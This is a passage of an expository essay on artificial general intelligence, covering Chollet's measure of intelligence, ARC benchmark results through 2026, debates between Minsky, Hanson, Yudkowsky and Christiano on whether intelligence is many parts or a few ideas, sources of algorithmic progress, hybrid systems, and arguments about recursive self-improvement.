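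In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, when their performance is averaged over every possible rule with equal weight. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result for search methods, including genetic algorithms.

The theorem holds because it weights all possible rules equally, but that weighting does not describe the actual world. Almost all possible rules have no pattern. With 100 inputs there are about 10<sup>30</sup> yes-or-no rules, and for nearly all of them the shortest description is roughly as long as a list of the answers. Real situations are much more regular. Heavier parcels usually cost more to send, and a light that came on yesterday when someone pressed the switch will probably do so today. A learner that favours such regularities can therefore do well in the actual world, even though it does worse in patternless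 ones.

The theorem also applies to human brains, yet people can learn both chess and cooking. It does establish that a learner needs assumptions that suit its environment. A general learner for the real world must therefore start with good assumptions or acquire them in training, but it can still be general in the sense that matters for AGI.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that tests of skill cannot measure a machine's intelligence, because its developers can make it as skilled as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones.

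TD-Gammon played backgammon almost as well as Robertie but learned far less efficiently. Someone who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000 games, about a quarter of the number TD-Gammon needed. The program also could not learn anything except backgammon.

This also explains why Deep Blue's victory proved so little. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things. A chess program's skill, however, may come from the intelligence of its programmers.

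Chollet distinguished three degrees of generalisation:

- **Local:** handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs.
- **Broad:** handling a whole area of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- **Extreme:** handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones, as people can.

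In 2019, François Chollet wrote that machine learning had been concerned with local generalization since the 1950s, and that arguably no existing system had achieved broad generalization.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An employer would also care about skill. A system that learned slowly but could eventually do every job would meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI but score badly on Chollet's.

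### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games in which players have to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by trying things. A model's score on each level is the square of the ratio between the number of actions a typical successful person takes and the number the model takes, so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game,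 with twice the person's number of actions, would score about 1.7%. At the release, no frontier model reached 1%.

The table shows how quickly this changed. The standard setup gives every model the same simple software, which carries forward the notes the model writes. The adapted setup uses the AI company's own settings, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

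| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
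| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from the foundation, which is publicly known as ARC Prize. Chollet and colleagues reported the o3 score when they introduced ARC-AGI-2, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives the GPT-5 score. The 70.3% comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which puts Claude Fable 5.2 higher, at 81.2%, in the standard setup.

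In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore did not guarantee skill at another, although part of the gap came from the software around the model.

### Which test setup is fair?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn, using only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI turned on the settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

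Software around a model can also contain the answer. With a human-written strategy for a few known games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. Such a strategy is a new form of hand-made feature, and the improved score measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

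The distinction is reasonable. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so the adapted score is the better guide to what a system can do in practice. The standard score measures how well a model decides for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as an ability a future AGI should have.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On 96% of levels in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. By this measure, the best models now learn these games faster than most people do, but at a higher cost. GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers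 about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### How much of the score is general ability?

High scores could also come from practising for the test. Laboratories can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this has happened with the two earlier tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it points out that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which test it was taking or what the numbers stood for.

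A small model can solve many grid puzzles after practising only on puzzles of that kind. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million adjustable numbers, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Simpler methods can also score well. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that brute-force search through possible programs could have reached 49% on ARC-AGI-1 as early as 2020. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with an evolutionary search and no neural network.

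ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but laboratories can still train on games of the same type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one of Ning's games combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on one genre of game, though his test could not show what training data Anthropic had used.

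Practice is much less likely to explain everything these models do. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended, and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Cognizant's small transformer could do none of this. The claim that learning programs can handle only tasks like those they have already seen no longer fits the evidence. A weaker claim, that they do better the closer a task is to their training, fits Ning's results and is also partly true of people.

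The ARC scores don't fully answer Chollet's question, because they count only a model's actions during the game. His definition also covers the experience a system had beforehand, and today's models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A defender of the models could answer that people start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. There is no agreed way to compare that inheritance with a training set. So although the scores show that a trained model can learn a new game quickly, they can't settle whether the whole process of making one is as efficient as a human childhood.

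The games are also much tidier than ordinary life. ARC Prize notes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that every game has a fixed goal. It still calls Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

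## Many specialised parts or a few central ideas

One language model can now translate, write software and learn an unfamiliar game, tasks that once needed separate programs. Long before such models existed, people disagreed about what a system that general would require. Some thought general intelligence was a very large collection of specialised abilities, which engineers could build one at a time. Others thought it depended on a few central mechanisms, and that narrow programs without them would stay narrow no matter how many were combined. MYCIN and Deep Blue were early parts of AGI if the first group was right, but they may have contained nothing that AGI needs if the second was.

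### Why intelligence might be many parts

Marvin Minsky gave the best-known version of the first view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a society of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, a process called Builder only switches on other processes, which start the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. Adding a block means finding it, picking it up and putting it down, and those steps break down further into looking, moving and grasping. Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence "stems from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

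Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI, reached a similar view from the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he reasons that most of the value of tools lies in the specialised ones, and that intelligence is probably no exception. Innovation also tends to arrive in small pieces. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly after 1800, and the biggest jumps were a small part of the total. Citations show a similar pattern in every academic field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share. (Citations measure how often researchers mention a paper, though, and not how much it improved anything.)

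On this view, AlphaGo's victory was one piece among a great many, and Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. He said he might change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

Nick Szabo added an economic argument in 2011. He thought that even if someone could build a general machine, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the market. This still holds for chess, where a dedicated program beats any language model, but his forecast has held up poorly for writing, programming and answering questions, where the leading products are general models.

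### Why it might be a few central ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, is the best-known defender of the second view. He relies mainly on human evolution, most fully in a debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). The argument can be put in three steps:

1. People can do nuclear physics, which none of their distant ancestors did.
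2. Natural selection builds an ability specially for a task only if the task helped ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. So the ability to do nuclear physics comes from something that evolved for other purposes, such as chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and turned out to apply much more widely.

This is a good argument against a separate inborn module for every task, but it doesn't show that the widely applicable part is small or simple. Minsky could answer that physics draws on dozens of older abilities, including counting, picturing objects in space and using language.

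### The 2008 exchange over Schank's pessimism

Roger Schank, who had learned from his story-reading programs how much knowledge a program needs, revised his forecast in 2008. In the 1970s and 1980s he had told reporters that machines as clever as people would arrive in his lifetime. He now expected "specialized intelligences" instead, such as one covering every shipping accident and its cause, and another expert in sales. He wrote that AI in the traditional sense would not come in his lifetime or his grandson's.

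Hanson quoted this on the blog he shared with Yudkowsky and said he had come to much the same view after nine years of AI research. He wrote that experienced researchers believed AI needed a great many small innovations. They had a rough idea of how many were needed and how quickly new ones appeared, so they could tell that the goal was far off. People who looked for big new ideas, he said, mostly rediscovered old ones.

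Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers were in the position of evolution before people appeared. Each special-purpose system took them a lot of work, he said, so they concluded that general-purpose systems were impossible, although they were general-purpose systems themselves. Hanson thought that although our primate ancestors must have lacked at least one big innovation, AI researchers might already have all the big ones and lack only small ones. Yudkowsky found this suggestion very odd, because he did not understand some basic things about how a mind reasons about itself and knew of nobody who did.

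They also disagreed about how much weight Schank's experience deserved. Hanson pointed out that Schank had far more experience than Yudkowsky in trying to build such systems. Yudkowsky answered that knowing a lot about the mind does not make anyone good at forecasting sixty years ahead.

Schank died in January 2023, about six weeks before GPT-4 appeared. His forecast for his own lifetime was arguably right, but his picture of separate specialists was not. A current chatbot can discuss both shipping accidents and sales, having learned about both in the same training. Later developments also weakened both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, which makes it doubtful that all the big ideas were in place in 2008. But OpenAI and its rivals built general models without first solving Yudkowsky's puzzle about self-reflection.

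### What happens after the thousandth program?

Two years later the dispute came up again in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called komponisto suspected that narrow AI and AGI differed only in quantity. He thought Yudkowsky's circle treated AGI like an unsolved mathematics problem that a few people might solve with one insight, whereas to him it looked like an engineering task on the scale of colonising Mars. Another commenter objected that engineers could at least write a to-do list for Mars, such as rockets, fuel and life support, but nobody could write one for AI. komponisto replied that building AGI meant assembling thousands to millions of narrow AI components.

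Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that he had a thousand modules, and then asked, "Then what happens, besides 'then a miracle occurs'?" He ruled out millions of modules because the human genome is too small. It has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, so a million modules would get 750 bytes each, about as much as a short paragraph. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

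komponisto answered that no miracle was needed. A machine with 1,000 abilities, including chess, walking and booking flights, would have as much effect on the world as a person. The previous version, with 900, would have been more like a squirrel that could play chess and search the web.

Yudkowsky then asked whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated. The commenter komponisto said they would, if a powerful enough optimisation process controlled how they cooperated. Another commenter, WrongBot, took this to mean that the animals would be intelligent provided something intelligent was in charge of them, which would be circular. komponisto explained that he had meant the process that built the collective, such as a team of programmers or natural selection, not a controller inside it. WrongBot accepted the clarification but still doubted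 that small modules were the quickest route.

The clarified answer isn't circular, but it leaves the builders with the hard problem of working out how the parts should cooperate. A sceptic in the thread asked how an archer fish's skill at shooting down insects and a chameleon's independently moving eyes would ever combine to produce reading. None of the species can read, so the builders would have to add nearly everything that reading requires.

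The example of reading also suggests a reply to the genome argument. Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. Yet people who learn to read develop a small area of the visual cortex that responds especially to written words. Brains can evidently form specialised parts through experience, so genes don't have to specify each one.

IBM's question-answering system Watson combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing questions and weighing possible answers, and it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Combining these techniques made Watson better at the quiz but did not produce a system that could take on other work. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports that moving the technology to insurance or call centres would have required significant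 reprogramming and new data scored by people.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, another forum post of the period, suggests one reason assembly is hard. Engineers can tune a single-ability program for that ability alone, but fitting it into an agent that does other things may make it much less efficient. The post's author expected progress to come from slowly refining expert systems, and asked why no program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did that in 2017, and learned Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

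### Would a car-driving module help with conversation?

In a 2012 forum thread, a commenter proposed that engineers should add a new module for each new problem and a supervisor to arbitrate between the modules. Someone replied that a machine could have modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, and still be unable to talk to anyone. The engineers would have to write a conversation module, and the driving module wouldn't help them do it. A defender of modules pointed out that human intelligence had started with the brain of a swimming fish and gained its other abilities one after another.

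The critic seems to have been right about driving, but learning from text and images can help a machine with physical tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it further to control a robot arm. The model succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the web training. A robot that has to pick up a hammer can use what people have written about hammers, but learning to grip one would teach it little about holding a conversation. So the ability that builders start with may matter more to a general system than the number of abilities they add.

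Language models have also supplied something like the missing supervisor. An AI agent can choose an ordinary program, such as a route planner or a chess engine, run it, and use the result in its next step. A thousand narrow programs can work together this way, but only because a model that was already fairly general chooses when to use them. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the 2010 exchange more than komponisto's.

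### Parts that are worth little until someone joins them

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, combined the two views. He thought a mind needed many different parts, including some specialised ones, but that most of its power came from how they helped each other, a principle he called cognitive synergy. For example, a memory system might help a planner by recalling similar plans, while the planner identifies what is worth storing. A comment in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* quotes him attributing the self to the dynamics that arise when many pattern-recognising programs "can really cooperate".

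Goertzel concluded that if most of the value comes from the interaction between the parts, half of a working design may show much less than half of the final ability. A narrow program built for a particular test will then beat a half-finished AGI on that test, and researchers who rely on the result will go in the wrong direction.

He may be right about some designs, but a project that shows no results for ten years could be either a partly built mind or a failure. To make the claim testable, the project's builders would have to predict in advance which two parts should improve each other and by how much. Without such a prediction, neither the successes nor the failures of the parts are evidence of whether the project is making progress.

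Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, repeat a related warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence can't necessarily be extended to meet the rest while keeping those it already meets. Their own first requirement was that no one should have to reprogram the system for a new task. Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, had similarly proposed in 2005 that researchers stop building a special-purpose system for each job and build one that people could teach to do any of them.

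Language models came close to Nilsson's plan and did not behave as Goertzel had led people to expect. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in 2019, and GPT-3 was better at a wide range of tasks a year later, so at least one route to general systems produced useful partial results along the way.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed mainly about how a system's abilities grow as it gains parts. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before an AI had enormous effects on the world, slightly worse AI would already have had very large ones. Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with 19 of 20 critical insights would not necessarily have 95% of the later system's ability.

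Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a program has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of jobs. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. A program that performs 19 of the steps perfectly but always fails at the other one finishes none.

Yudkowsky's own examples came from technology. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. A nuclear pile in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones is almost the same device as one in which each leads to 1.001. But if both start with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 left and the second has about 22 billion. He also said that no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. This example is weaker because people choose a currency largely for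 how many others already use it, which would produce one big winner even if its rivals were nearly as good.

Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's happen where few people have been trying. A field led by individual programmers can improve quickly when a large laboratory enters it, but he expected companies to invest so heavily in the technology behind AGI that no such easy gains would remain. A system with 19 of 20 parts can also be valuable if a person supplies the last one, so Christiano preferred to measure what people and AI could do together. He expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming.

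He also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises without predicting any. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would soon earn under $10 million a year, with revenue then doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

Coding assistants improved through a long series of mediocre versions, as Christiano expected, but their income grew much faster than he guessed. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 would give $160 million in 2025, and by that December Anthropic's programming agent alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose extremely fast during 2026, but several models had middling scores along the way.

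Yudkowsky showed that it is unsafe to infer a system's ability from the number of insights in it, but not that AI in particular would have a sharp threshold. So far, AI progress has looked more like fast, continuous improvement than a sudden jump.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the same "brain tech" as humans, yet they have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution produced this difference by changing fairly few genes, so some small improvements to a mind must open up a very wide range of new abilities at once.

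In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees are good at being chimpanzees, but nobody tried to make them produce technology. AI companies try to make every version useful, so systems well short of the human level should have large effects. Yudkowsky granted that this should change the curve somewhat, but he thought chimpanzees were useless because they were not general, and that nobody could have trained them to build a nuclear plant by trying harder.

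Experiments with children and apes give a clue to the difference. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities, and cause and effect. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%.

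If this is typical, people's advantage begins with learning from each other. One person raised alone could not design a nuclear plant either. Spacecraft came from thousands of years of small discoveries that people taught to their children and later wrote down. AI Impacts reports that Hanson reads the research similarly and thinks language and culture followed from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different architecture. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts.

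So the second kind of evidence that could have changed Hanson's mind has not appeared. Yudkowsky's example still gives his view some support, because a few modest changes were enough to start a process with huge results. But that process consisted of many small innovations, as Hanson would expect.

### Did language models improve through small changes or large ones?

Hanson's other test was whether single innovations ever greatly improve a system's performance. Older evidence supported his view. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that the improvements tended to be incremental.

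Language models look different. An earlier study estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to the same performance took about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern feature at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. For most features, the replacement less than doubled the computation needed.

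They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly undemanding level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation, but for a stricter level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017, and a much larger one by 2023:

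| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. Their combined total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, which many small innovations could explain. Even if they made up the whole gap, the two largest changes would still account for more than 70% of the progress.

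These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. They ran no experiments on the quality of training data, and they covered innovations only up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. They also cite a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If that article is right, much of the recent improvement could come from a great deal of work on selecting and cleaning text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, treats it as established that progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large scales.

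With those reservations, the transformer is the kind of single, large innovation that Hanson had asked for. Computing budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so a 77-fold gain equalled about three years of budget growth. But researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and Google's team got its result by removing the recurrent part and building the network around attention. The transformer could therefore be counted as one big insight or as the last of twenty small ones.

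The feature-by-feature experiments also bear on Goertzel's idea of synergy. All the changes together produced a gain of 7.9, while the product of their separate gains was 21.7. If the parts had strengthened each other, the combined gain would have exceeded that product. Several of the improvements apparently fixed the same problems, so having one made the next less useful. This result concerns efficiency in small networks and doesn't rule out synergy between, say, a memory and a planner.

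The two pictures of intelligence may also describe different things, one the way a system is trained and the other what the training produces. The procedure for training a language model is fairly short and consists mostly of a few ideas, such as predicting the next token, gradient descent and attention. The trained network is complex. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns of activity inside one of its models, many of them specialised, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for errors in computer code. Minsky's society of small parts describes that network reasonably well, but its parts came from training, while the makers of expert systems had to build theirs by hand.

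### AlphaGeometry with and without its language model

Hybrid systems, which join a learned model to hand-written symbolic software, test the parts view in another way. If both halves are essential, then the older symbolic tradition supplied a component of today's AI. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, is a good case because the researchers tested the halves separately. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C:

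1. The deduction program applies its rules of geometry to the given facts and lists everything that follows. The answer isn't on the list.
2. The language model suggests adding a point D halfway between B and C.
3. The deduction program tries again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they match, and the angles at B and C must be equal.

The deduction program never makes an invalid step, but it can't think of a new point. The language model can suggest points but is unreliable at proof. On 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the results were:

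| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction program alone | 14 |
| Deduction program with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

AlphaGeometry needed both its language model and its deduction program to solve 25 of the problems. But other researchers soon solved 21 by adding an older algebraic method to the deduction program, and in 2025 another team solved 28 with better hand-written heuristics and no neural network, which showed that symbolic software could do without the language model in this small field.

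Language models turned out not to need the symbolic software for olympiad mathematics as a whole. In 2024 Google DeepMind's entry combined an improved AlphaGeometry with AlphaProof, which writes proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the system took up to three days on some of them. It scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, working in plain language within the normal time limit. A system from the start-up Harmonic, which wrote its proofs in Lean, also solved five, so formal proof gave no visible advantage in finding solutions at this level.

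The value of formal proof is clearer in research, where no one has an answer key. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models in October 2026. About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. The rest had none, so the model evidently did not need a formal proof to find a result. But Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to check that.

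### Did hybrid systems vindicate symbolic AI?

In July 2025 Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the hybrid approach he had recommended for decades. Both models did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code, which manipulates symbols by exact rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists, Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Some of that gain probably came from searching the web rather than running code, but the general point is sound, since programming agents routinely rely on compilers and automated tests.

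The usual reply is that a model using Python is like an accountant using a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet makes the accountant faster and more accurate, but that doesn't mean accountants think in spreadsheets. On this view, the intelligence is in the model, which decides what to calculate, writes the program and interprets the result.

This is partly a disagreement about where the system ends. If the system includes the software that the model can call, symbolic programs are components of it, and removing them makes it worse. If the system is only the neural network, symbolic programs are tools it uses. The olympiad results support the second description for reasoning at that level, since the models achieved them without any such software. The first description is more accurate for long calculations and for checking research.

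Even the more generous description doesn't vindicate every kind of symbolic AI. MYCIN's rules and Cyc's assertions held knowledge about the world that people had typed in. Python and Lean hold almost no such knowledge and carry out exact steps on whatever the model gives them. The model learns about medicine or butter in training. The part of the symbolic tradition that survives in today's agents is therefore closer to the inference engine, which Schank had called a simple piece of software, than to the knowledge base, which Feigenbaum and Lenat had expected to contribute most.

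## What a program needs in order to improve itself repeatedly

People made nearly all the improvements to the programs described so far. Chemists supplied DENDRAL's rules, and researchers at Google invented the transformer. If a program could make such improvements itself, nobody would have to work out in advance how to build AGI. An expert system or a genetic algorithm might then be a step toward AGI even if it could do very little at first, provided it could start improving itself and keep going.

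### Self-improvement, recursion and bootstrapping

A program improves itself when it changes its own code, rules or settings and does its job better as a result. The improvement is recursive if the changed program is also better at making the next improvement. Bootstrapping means starting that process from a system much weaker than the one it is meant to produce.

Ordinary learning is self-improvement, but little of it is recursive. Better weights helped Samuel's checkers program both play and learn, but nothing it learned about checkers would have helped it rewrite its learning procedure.

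A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, is a less obvious case. Engineers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose a new compiler produces faster programs than the old one. When the old compiler translates the new one, the resulting copy takes 60 seconds to process a large program. When that copy compiles its own source code, the next copy processes the same program in 40 seconds. But both copies produce identical output, so a third round gives the same 40-second compiler again. Engineers call this bootstrapping too, although the speed improves only once.

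### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had imagined a machine "baby Newton" in 1962, published the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
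3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

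The third step might not hold, because a machine could be much better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. Good could answer that people designed this machine, so a better designer should be able to design a still better one. That is plausible if the method people used could still produce better machines, but less so if they were already near its limit.

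Good's argument also starts with a machine that already exceeds human ability. It gives no reason to think that a much weaker program could reach that level by itself.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premises explicit in 2010. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse:

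1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

To support the second premise, Chalmers argued that the first AI would come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't get ever cleverer children by doing it better. He thought programming and machine learning were probably extendible, but he was less sure about copying a human brain into a computer.

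Training language models has been an extendible method so far, since larger networks and more text have produced more capable models. Extending the method also has to lead to greater general intelligence. IBM could have extended Deep Blue with more processors, but this would only have improved its chess.

For the third premise, Chalmers relied on the idea that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows without limit. But he recognised that returns might diminish. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The premise therefore requires gains that don't shrink in this way, and whether AI research can sustain them is an empirical question.

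### Seed AI

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that builders could start before human-level AI existed, with a seed AI, his term for a program designed to understand, modify and improve itself. Programmers would make most of the improvements at first, and the program would take over more of the work as it became more capable.

He thought such a program would have advantages that people lack. It could read its own source code and test changes on a copy of itself, whereas people can't inspect or rewire their own neurons. These advantages are real, but a program can read its code without understanding it. If skilled programmers found the seed difficult to write, a far less skilled program will probably find it difficult to improve. A seed that could do its programmers' work might already be most of the way to AGI.

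A defender could answer that the seed only needs to be good at programming and testing. Computers are already better than people at running thousands of tests, so a narrow program might do enough of the work to start improving itself.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, described a very cautious kind of self-improving program in 2003. His Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making:

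1. The machine starts with a program for solving ordinary problems and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise.
2. While the first program works on problems, the second works through possible proofs.
3. The second program looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would bring more reward than continuing to search.
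4. If it finds one, the machine switches to the new code, which may include a new way of searching for proofs.

The machine accepts a change only if it can prove that searching for a better one first isn't worth the delay. Otherwise, a small improvement could prevent a larger one.

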